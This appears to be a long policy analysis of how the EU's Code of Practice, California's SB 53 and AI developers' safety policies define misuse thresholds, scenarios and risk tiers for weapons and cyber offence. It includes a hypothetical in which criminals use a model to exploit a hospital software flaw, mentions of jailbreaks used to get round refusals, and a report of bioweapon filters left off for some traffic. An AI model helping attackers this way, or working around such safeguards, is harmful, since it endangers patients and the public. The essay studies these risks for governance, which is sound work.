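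The descriptions of the weapons risk and the cyber risk both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is close to the idea behind developers' actor-based thresholds. This covers a biology graduate who could not make a pathogen before and now can. Both descriptions also include "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", which covers trained virologists who could already make something dangerous and can now make something worse. A company that studied only novices would assess only the first of these. Neither description specifies the malicious actors' level of education, budget or group size.

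### Writing the scenario

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to write systemic risk scenarios for each risk they identify. The one-sentence measure requires the scenarios to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines them only as scenarios in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. Neither passage mentions an attacker, a target, a number of victims or a baseline.

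A company could therefore try to submit a scenario as vague as "criminals use the model to attack a hospital". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could reasonably object that this scenario is not "appropriate". The glossary defines that word as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and nobody can estimate the probability of something so vague. Appendix 3.2 also requires testers to take into account the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", which they can do only if the scenario includes one. So a scenario about misuse should in practice describe who is misusing the model, although the measure on scenarios never requires it.

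*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds fuller scenarios, each from an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the method of attack. There are far too many combinations to study, so the method discards implausible ones, such as the least capable attackers going after well-guarded defence targets. It then favours scenarios in which a language model's abilities should matter most, and adds a few that were impossible before such models existed. One scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) pairs a relatively capable criminal group with a small company. The group breaks in through a public-facing application, then demands money to unlock the data and keep it private.

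Suppose a signatory is about to release a new model and writes this scenario for cyber offence. Six criminals rent ransomware and have never found a software flaw themselves. They ask the model to examine a remote-access program that many European hospitals use. The model finds an unreported flaw, writes code to exploit it and adapts the code to each hospital's network. The criminals choose the targets and approve every step. Within a week they have locked the computers of 40 hospitals in three countries, and ambulances are driving patients to towns an hour away.

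This isn't a catastrophic risk under California's law, because the criminals supervise the model throughout. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it is clearly a cyber offence risk, and the signatory has to take it through every remaining step of the Code's process.

### Modelling and testing

Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model the risk by building on the scenarios and setting out the pathways by which it might come about. In this example, the pathway has five stages: choosing targets, finding a flaw, writing the exploit, moving through each network and locking the machines. The six criminals can already do the first and the last. The company would examine the second and third most closely, because the criminals could not get past them without the AI model.

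It would also have to look beyond the six. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of the malicious actors who might misuse a model. The same ability is more dangerous if 300 such groups are active than if three are. The list also includes adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) singles out as closely matching the problems of AI agents.

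The company then tests the model under Measure 3.2, which allows any choice of method, such as benchmarks, adversarial testing or human uplift studies. For this scenario, the company builds 20 practice networks that resemble a hospital's, each with an undiscovered flaw, and records how many the model can take over.

How hard the testers must try depends on the actor in the scenario, because Appendix 3.2 requires them to be at least as good as the relevant misuse actors at drawing abilities out of the model. Suppose the model refuses all 20 tasks. The company would learn very little from that score of zero if the six criminals could buy a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round refusals, for €50. The testers would need to get round the refusals too, and to give the model whatever hacking tools the criminals have.

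This probably doesn't let a company justify weak testing by writing a scenario with unskilled attackers. The same appendix requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of missing an ability, so the attackers' skill sets only a minimum for the testing. A scenario with unrealistically weak attackers could still distort the next step, where the company estimates how often they would succeed.

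### Estimating probability and severity

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. Suppose the company's experts put the yearly chance of an attack on this scale at 2% without the model and 10% with the model if it has no safeguards. They expect such an attack to delay treatment, causing death or serious harm to between 5 and 40 patients, and to do between €200 million and €600 million in damage.

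Even the top of each range is below the state laws' figures, but that doesn't end the assessment in Europe. The company need not write any of these numbers down, because the measure allows estimates that are quantitative, qualitative or something in between. One of its examples is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The example closest to a statutory figure is a percentage range next to a range of damage in euros, with the numbers left blank, and none of the examples includes a number of deaths.

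A second company could therefore study the same hospital attack, call it "possible" and "severe", and also satisfy the wording. Nobody could then tell whether the two companies agreed. This freedom is defensible because there is little good data on rare attacks, and an unsupported estimate of 10% can mislead people more than the word "possible". But cybersecurity is one of the better fields for numerical estimates, partly because insurers want them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a method called FAIR, which breaks a cyber risk into measurable factors and simulates many possible outcomes to estimate the expected yearly financial loss. The paper also stresses that a coherent scenario has to come first, which is another reason to distrust a one-line scenario.

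The Code doesn't fix a baseline either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a baseline in which attackers make no significant use of AI, and counts any risk that AI adds as marginal risk. On that baseline, the model in the example adds 8 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, and it would add less if the baseline included older AI models. The lack of a fixed baseline is already a practical problem for biological risks. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI on October 19, 2026, found that companies' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

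### Setting the tiers

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define systemic risk tiers. The earlier steps had them describe people and estimate harm, but they must define the tiers in terms of what the model can do. They may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached.

A tier defined as "an expected 50 deaths a year" would break this rule because it names no capability. "Can take over a hospital network unaided, where we estimate more than 50 deaths a year" would be allowed. An actor-based threshold such as "Can significantly help someone with a basic technical background" is less clear. It describes the model's ability by its effect on a person, so it is arguably a capability, but it isn't measurable until the company names a test and a passing score. Tiers are compulsory for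 the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

The company in the example might settle on these three tiers, all of them invented here:

| Tier | What the model can do | Test result that reaches the tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write working attack code for a flaw that others have already published | Succeeds on at least 50 of 100 published flaws |
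| 2 | Find an unreported flaw and use it to take over a hospital-sized network with ordinary defences | Takes over at least 6 of 20 practice networks |
| 3 | Do the same while a full-time security team defends the network | Takes over at least 2 of 20 defended networks |

The hospital scenario explains why tier 2 is set where it is, since the criminals couldn't find and exploit an unreported flaw themselves. The six criminals and the patients belong in the company's reasons for choosing the tier and don't appear in the table. Measure 4.1 requires a company to justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. This justification is the only firm link between the estimates of harm and the capability levels, and the Code gives no formula for deriving one from the other.

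The final text also gives tiers a less definite meaning than the drafters had once planned. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, was the basis for the last round of drafting. Lexis+, a legal news service, reported that a draft from that spring would have companies separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. An early template framework by METR, which AI developers could adapt, used the same idea. It defined an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" as a level at which the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Its sample tier for cyber offence was a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The template already included scenarios, so mainly the tiers changed.

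In the final Code, a tier marks a level of risk, and no tier is called unacceptable. The company explains separately what it will do when a model reaches each tier. This is more flexible, since whether a capability is tolerable can depend on the safeguards around it. It also makes a published tier less informative, because knowing that a model has reached tier 2 doesn't tell a reader whether the risk is acceptable. In August, METR (2025) rewrote its template for the final text, with a separate section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

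A signatory's framework must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. If the company in the example had previously reached only tier 1, it should have forecast when it would reach tier 2.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

In testing, the new model takes over 5 of the 20 practice networks. Tier 2 begins at 6, so the model seems to be just below it. But Measure 4.1 requires the company's decision to include a safety margin that reflects possible improvements in the model after testing, possible weaknesses in the tests and the chance that safeguards will fail. With only 20 networks, the result also depends on luck, and a repeat of the test could easily give 3 or 7. If the company has decided in advance to treat any model that takes over 4 or more networks as tier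 2, this model is in tier 2.

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, only that it must be appropriate for the risk. A company that allowed for an error of only half a network would have put the same model in tier 1.

Reaching the tier doesn't by itself make the risk unacceptable. But the company decides that the risk is unacceptable at a yearly chance of 10%, so Measure 4.2 applies. Signatories may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance decision.

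So the company blocks requests for attack code, offers its security features only to vetted customers, and watches for accounts that probe many networks. It then repeats the test with these safeguards on. Testers as persistent as the criminals now get the model to take over only 1 network in 20, and the experts lower the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 3%. The underlying model can still do everything it could before, so it stays in tier 2, but the risk it adds has fallen to 1 percentage point a year.

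The company decides whether 3% is acceptable, and must give detailed reasons in a report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the model at full ability, so the AI Office would see both the 3% and the 10%. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the reasons would no longer hold. One might be the spread online of a jailbreak that defeats the new filters.

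The company must also reach a conclusion about its overall systemic risk, considering the hospital attack together with biological weapons, loss of control, manipulation and anything it found on the open track. These risks have no common unit. If the cyber estimate is 3% and the manipulation estimate is "moderate", the company cannot add them and must judge the overall risk itself.

On paper, Measure 4.2 is stricter than SB 53. Signatories to the Code commit not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable, whereas SB 53 lets a company release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. But signatories also write the test for what is acceptable, while California's legislators fixed the size of the harm themselves. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major AI framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specified how to verify that a system meets the standard. *Global AI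 Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the Code for giving companies too little guidance on turning its tiers and risk indicators into effective risk management.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. Choices such as when to stop testing affect how safe a model is, but companies don't have to disclose them as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would help an outsider see that one company stops at 4 networks and another at 6, though it wouldn't settle which is right.

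### Protecting the model from thieves

The 3% estimate depends on the criminals only being able to use the model through the company's own service. If they stole the weights, they could run the model without filters or monitoring, and the estimate would rise back towards 10%. Measure 6.1 therefore requires a security goal that specifies which threat actors the company will protect the model against. These must include non-state outside groups, insiders and any other attackers the company should expect.

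Here the Code does describe a specific actor. The outside group is roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The €1 million is the only specific sum of money in the chapter, and it is an attacker's budget, whereas the dollar figure in California's definition is an amount of damage.

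The description covers people who would attack the developer, not customers who would misuse the model. The six criminals in the scenario are much less capable than the ten professionals, so they probably couldn't steal the weights themselves, but they might buy them from someone who could.

The duty to protect a model against theft doesn't apply if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing. This exception works like a baseline that includes other AI models. California takes the opposite approach and still counts information that people can get only from another foundation model.

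### Amendments and guidance in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on July 8. The Commission's question-and-answer page, updated on July 20, still describes systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities and significant impact on the EU market, and gives 10^25 operations as the threshold for the presumption. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can use fines to enforce the duties on models with systemic risk.

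Newer official guidance deals with other parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on October 28, interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, but doesn't cover what belongs in a scenario or how high a tier should be. The AI Office has also presented a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside testers, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

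GovAI's October report comes closer to addressing the gap. It recommends that companies specify a response to each capability threshold and report biological uplift in a standard format, so that the AI Office can compare results across companies. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code. The Commission has said that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review would be due no later than the summer of 2027.

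## Developers' thresholds: who is helped, to do what, compared with what

The EU's Code of Practice lets each company choose the attackers in its scenarios. In their own safety policies, developers usually specify the attacker in the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has two such thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models.

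CB-1 is the current form of the threshold in the first section. It covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds and applies to known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers weapons that don't exist yet. A model reaches it if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Each threshold combines an actor, an amount of help, a baseline and a harm, although developers sometimes leave one unstated. Changing any of the four can change whether the same model meets the threshold.

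### The actor and the help

The actor in CB-1 is someone like the biology graduate in the first section. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this person more fully, as someone with funding and up to a year to spend but no specialised expertise at the start. The actor in CB-2 is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that real attackers could plausibly put together.

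The graduate is copying a known weapon, while the team of experts is designing a new one. Because the tasks differ, models won't necessarily become useful to experts first, even though a novice needs more help than an expert with the same task.

Anthropic is concerned about novices because there are so many of them. The company wrote in version 2.2 that help at this level could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a pathogen to kill people if they could. The expected number of attackers would be 0.1 among 10,000 trained virologists and 200 among 20 million science graduates. A threshold that describes a graduate therefore implies a rough guess about harm, even if it doesn't specify a number of victims.

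CB-1 specifies "significant" help, a term Anthropic has never quantified. In a footnote to version 2.2, the company said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It planned to share a list of the abilities that would worry it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body, but otherwise kept the list confidential, so other outsiders can't check a model against it.

The choice between "and" and "or" also affects what a threshold covers. The main text of version 2.2 covered help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but its appendix covered help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that is useless in the laboratory but gives excellent advice on spreading an agent the user already has would meet the appendix's wording but arguably not the main text's. Version 3.4 uses only the "and" wording.

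CB-2 differs in requiring the model to "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert. With the model's help, a team that would otherwise have needed one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists must be able to do everything from designing the agent to releasing it. This test is more concrete than "significant help" and much harder for a model to meet. A model that did 80% of the specialist's work but left the team unable to do the rest would not meet it.

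### Fixed and moving baselines

In version 2.2, Anthropic compared what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to understand how much risk the current generations of models were creating, and conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. People who take part in a test today have already used newer tools and read newer websites, and they can't unlearn what they learned from them.

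Comparing models with the resources of a fixed year prevents a company from passing the threshold in steps too small to count. Suppose a graduate has a 2% chance of making a pathogen with 2023 resources, each new generation of models adds 3 percentage points, and the company regards 5 points as significant. If the company compares each model only with the previous generation, none crosses the threshold, even when the graduate's chance has reached 20%. The second generation would cross it in a comparison with 2023, because the graduate's chance would have risen by 6 points.

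The baseline year also matters. OpenAI's is 2021, before ChatGPT was released, while Anthropic's is after the release. A model exactly as useful to the graduate as a good 2023 chatbot would provide some uplift by OpenAI's measure and none by Anthropic's.

Version 3.4 keeps the 2023 baseline in a footnote to CB-2, which compares against a world with only the best AI models of that year. The February 2026 rewrite removed the reference to 2023 from CB-1 and left it with no stated baseline, so a reader can't tell from the threshold alone whether the graduate in the comparison may use a recent downloadable model.

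One reasonable objection to any fixed baseline is that withholding a new model prevents few attacks if a free one already gives the graduate most of the help they need, however much both improve on what was available in 2023. Anthropic deals with this separately, in what it calls a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The company may rely on such an argument when it decides whether to go ahead, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must both approve.

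A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold measured against 2023 if competitors' models are about as dangerous. Anthropic promises to acknowledge in such a case that the absolute risk is significant. The threshold is still useful because crossing it commits the company to stating the danger, but it doesn't determine whether the company releases the model.

### A difference of degree from the statutes

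Most elements of Anthropic's thresholds have a counterpart in SB 53's weapons clause, so the thresholds and the law differ less than they seem to.

| Part | SB 53, weapons clause | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone | People with basic technical backgrounds | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Help | Expert-level assistance and a material contribution to the harm | Significant help | Replacing a world-leading specialist |
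| Baseline | Public information from sources other than foundation models | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic defines the actors fairly exactly but the harm much less so, whereas the legislators defined the harm exactly and left the actor open. The comparison with COVID-19 still gives a rough figure for the harm. The pandemic killed at least 7 million people, so CB-2 is aimed at harm more than 100,000 times larger than California's threshold of 50.

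CB-1 is harder to place on the same scale. In a note near the start of version 3.4, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense of the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It handles SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. If "catastrophic damages" has the same meaning, a nerve agent that could kill 60 people in a station would do far too little harm to meet CB-1, although the deaths would exceed the legal figure. If the phrase has its looser everyday meaning, 60 deaths may be enough. The second reading fits the threshold's wording better, since few weapons that a science graduate could make would destabilise the world, but Anthropic hasn't said which it intends.

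SB 53 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's thresholds covered all four until version 3.0, which dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that helped someone build a dirty bomb could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without reaching CB-1 or CB-2.

Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025, Anthropic listed them as a danger it needed to investigate before it could set one, and version 3.4 still doesn't include one. Under the EU's Code, a risk assessment would have to cover the six criminals in the previous section, who locked the computers of 40 hospitals, but none of Anthropic's thresholds describes them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats, although he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough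 on their own. That argument is about the size of the harm, which suggests that the choice of threats in this policy depends a good deal on harm, before any actor is considered.

### Harm in other developers' policies

OpenAI has come closer to the statutes by giving figures. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a harm was severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. The casualty figure is dozens of times the one in California's SB 53, and the dollar figure is hundreds of times higher. The kind of loss also differs. Sales lost while a factory sits idle for a week are economic damage, but they may not be damage to property under SB 53.

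These figures worked differently from a legal definition. They determined which dangers OpenAI would track, but the company set the levels within those dangers by capability. A model reached the "High" level for biology because it could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, not because somebody had estimated 3,000 deaths.

Google DeepMind combined the two approaches in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold for weapons concerned help for actors with limited resources, but the help had to result in "additional expected harm" at a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A model that adds a 1% chance of an attack killing 10,000 people adds 100 expected deaths, and so does a model that adds a 10% chance of one killing 1,000. To apply the threshold strictly, the company would need to estimate deaths as well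 as test the model.

In its 2025 framework, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, identified scenarios that could produce them, and then considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This approach resembles the legislators' in starting from the harm. But "uniquely enable" is a much stricter test than SB 53's material contribution, because a model could make an attack easier without being the only way to carry it out.

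xAI, with its greater reliance on benchmark scores, is furthest from the graduate, because a score alone doesn't show which people the model could help.

These wordings all date from 2025, and developers revise their policies often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

### From state programmes to scarce experts

Anthropic's policy has used the same wording about people with basic technical backgrounds since at least March 2025, though the harm clause is newer. Anthropic added the higher threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), rewrote it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and replaced it three months later in version 3.3. Version 3.4 kept the new wording.

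| Version and date | Actor | Help | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for example through new designs or much faster work | The world in 2023 | None stated |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None stated | Far beyond COVID-19 |
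| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replacing one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The first version of the threshold was about governments. Anthropic defined it in 2025 as bringing a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Suppose a mid-sized country employs twenty such biologists, and a wealthy religious sect employs twenty more with the same training. On the wording alone, a model that transformed the work of both groups would cross the threshold because of the country and not the sect, which isn't a state programme.

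Version 3.0 brought the sect into scope by referring to threat actors in general, but it also raised the required harm. In 2025 any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon was enough, but from February 2026 the weapon had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 2.1 would have covered a model that could help a government make a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, while version 3.0 did not cover such a model, no matter whom it could help.

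Version 3.3 widened the threshold substantially by lowering that requirement again, to a weapon comparable to COVID-19. But in the same revision Anthropic narrowed what counts as help, which excludes some cases that both earlier versions would probably have covered.

Suppose the country already employs one of the world's leading specialists, and the model cuts the time needed to develop a new pathogen from six years to two. Version 2.1 explicitly mentioned "substantially accelerating existing processes", and under version 3.0 saving four years would surely have been significant help. Under version 3.3 the model doesn't reach the threshold, even though the weapon might exist four years earlier, because the country already has a specialist and the model doesn't replace one.

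Mowshowitz makes a similar objection. He accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries about a threshold that considers only that path. Anthropic explained the change only by saying it would "better track the threat model of concern". The company presumably thinks a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to such weapons today. If so, a model that only speeds up other tasks would leave that obstacle in place. This reasoning is plausible for a team with no specialist, but it doesn't address a country that already has one.

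The two current thresholds also leave a gap. They don't cover a well-resourced team that uses a model to make a known weapon, because the team is too skilled for CB-1 and the weapon isn't new enough for CB-2. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic presumes that AI makes little difference here because such a team could already do the work. He replies that making a task much easier still matters, even for people who could already do it. The gap may be fairly small in practice, since a model that is very useful to the team would often be useful to a graduate too, and would then reach CB-1.

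The consequences of crossing a threshold changed along with the wording. Under version 2.2, a model that reached the lower threshold required specified safeguards, though Anthropic reserved the right to lower those safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 turned the thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry and listed separately what Anthropic would do by itself. Anthropic argued that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.

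For CB-2, the industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it would make attackers significantly more likely to cause this sort of harm. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the recommendation unless other developers do.

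### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first had to apply the lower threshold to a borderline case in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The company gave the model its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, then in force, Anthropic could keep the weaker safeguards only if it showed that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It also had to test whether even stronger safeguards were necessary.

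Suppose the tests suggested that the model raised a graduate's chance of success by between 4 and 9 percentage points, and the company regarded 7 as significant. Nobody could tell whether the model had crossed that threshold, and under this rule, being unable to rule it out was enough to require the stronger safeguards.

Version 3.4 treats uncertainty less strictly. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and discuss in it whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold. The company writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide this. It can now be enough for Anthropic to believe that a model is probably below a threshold. The gentic.news article argues that gaps in measurement push such judgments toward "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would push them the other way. The argument is sound where a missing test result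 counts as no evidence of danger, a practice the 2025 rule guarded against.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

By the summer of 2026, the lower threshold, CB-1, was no longer in dispute. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a public report on the model's testing, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

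That last admission shows how much a threshold's wording can matter. Version 3.0 required that a model be able to significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Mythos 5 without safeguards would seem to meet that requirement. Whether it would have crossed the old threshold depends on the weapon, which also had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Under the newer wording, the decisive issue was whether the model could replace the specialist.

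The Risk Report followed on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic considered known and novel weapons separately. Mowshowitz's commentary describes how the company reached its conclusions.

The company began with the attackers it feared, such as terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible. It focused on biological weapons that could start a pandemic, because an attack with a chemical, or with a biological agent that doesn't spread by itself, would be much smaller. It thought that a novel pathogen could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, but that a pathogen alone was unlikely to cause human extinction.

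For novel weapons, Anthropic then broke the route to a catastrophe into three events and gave each a range:

- The chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade.

Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for one actor, and multiplying the three highest gives 1 in 500. For ten actors, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz reports these same overall figures, so the company seems to have had about ten actors in mind.

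The upper figure of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. That sounds small, but Anthropic itself notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A chance of 0.2% would then still mean tens of billions a year, many times the $1 billion in the state laws. (The statutory figure applies to the damage from one incident, so the two sums measure different things.)

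Mowshowitz considers even the upper estimate too low. He thinks large states have attempted such programmes often enough to make 10% a poor ceiling for the first figure, and that accidental release is more likely than the third figure implies. He also objects to treating the top of the range as a cautious choice, because the three-step account of the danger might itself be wrong, and the true risk could then lie outside the range. His objection seems right for the second figure in particular, since the chance of a successful attempt depends on how much the model helps, which the assessment was meant to determine.

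Anthropic then judged how much the models could help. It relied on their performance on realistic biological tasks, comparisons with experts, uplift trials and the impressions of specialists who had used the models, and it gave little weight to quizzes on technical knowledge. According to this evidence, Mythos 5 gave real help but was weak at coming up with ideas and at strategic judgment, such as identifying which line of work was worth pursuing.

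The model's weaknesses decided the outcome because CB-2 requires a replacement for a leading specialist. A specialist who knew every technique but couldn't tell a promising design from a hopeless one would be of limited use to a team with nobody else to ask. Anthropic also argued that the model's poor strategic judgment makes an attacker unlikely to gain much from a single conversation with it.

Mowshowitz disagrees with this last point. He argues that a team with good strategic judgment might be stuck on a single technical problem, and that one good answer could then be enough. But his example fits the old wording of the threshold better than the new one. A team that needs only one answer wasn't missing a specialist for the whole project, so a model that supplies the answer hasn't replaced one.

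Anthropic concluded that its models could not yet replace the scarce experts. It rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low but stressed the substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to a news story carried by Webull. The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern what a model could do for an attacker, while the ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic could therefore say both that Mythos 5 was able to help a graduate with a known weapon and that the risk of such weapons was low.

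The low rating therefore depends on the safeguards working, and the report disclosed that some of them had not been running on all traffic. Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on certain traffic from contractors, who were giving feedback on the models' answers, because that traffic was labeled for internal use. Mowshowitz puts the scale at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

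Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Contractors who rate a chatbot's answers are probably much less dangerous than the general public. Still, the fault lasted eleven months, which makes it harder to trust a low risk rating that assumes the filters are on.

Under the company's rules, its own experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't. Version 3.4 requires such a review only if the company has heavily redacted a report and the report covers a model that meets the company's threshold for automating AI research. The company can therefore publish a judgment about weapons without an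 outside review.

### How many experts a verdict rests on

Anthropic made the same judgment about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, treating it as CB-1 and finding it below CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the LessWrong forum, examined the public evidence and agreed that the model probably didn't cross the higher threshold, but criticized the evidence as thin.

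Most of the case rested on human experts who had tried to get useful help from the model and found its judgment and ideas inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. With so few people, replacing one expert with another could change the overall impression. If three in ten qualified chemists would have found the model good enough to replace a specialist, a randomly chosen panel of three would include none of them about a third of the time.

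The automated tests have a different weakness, which is that they may understate what a model can do. In one, the model had to predict and design sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, based on typical pay of about $150 to $250 an hour for researchers in this field. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so a team with millions of dollars might get better results from the same model.

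This matters more for CB-2 than for CB-1 because the actors have different resources. A graduate working alone might stop at $50, but the team in CB-2 could easily spend $50,000 on a single question, so a test for that threshold should allow the model a budget closer to the team's.

The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had let outside organisations test a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as acting autonomously. They recommended giving a third party access to the unpublished data behind the decision and answering its follow-up questions. The third party could then at least find out whether the three chemists had agreed.

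## From help for an actor to an expected number of deaths

Even if the three chemists had agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace a leading specialist, that wouldn't have settled whether the model posed a catastrophic risk under SB 53. They were judging how much the model would help a team, but the likely number of casualties also depends on how many such teams exist, how often they succeed and how deadly a success is.

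A short calculation connects the help to the harm. For one kind of actor and one kind of attack:

> expected qualifying incidents a year = number of actors who try × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success passes the legal harm figure

A qualifying incident here is a single attack that exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An analyst does the calculation twice, once for attackers who have the model and once for attackers who have only the baseline tools. The difference is the risk that the model adds. No state law prescribes this calculation, though Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" comes close to it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to compare developers' policies, but that formula ends with the average harm per successful attack instead of the chance of exceeding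 a fixed threshold.

The number of actors who try includes only people or groups who make a serious attempt that year, and the formula assumes that each makes one attempt. Police and intelligence services know about the plots they have uncovered, and a developer can see suspicious requests on its own service. Neither would notice someone who downloads an open-weight model and works alone.

Researchers can partly measure the chance of success by giving the model to some volunteers and not to others. But an attack has many steps, and no ethical trial could include all of them.

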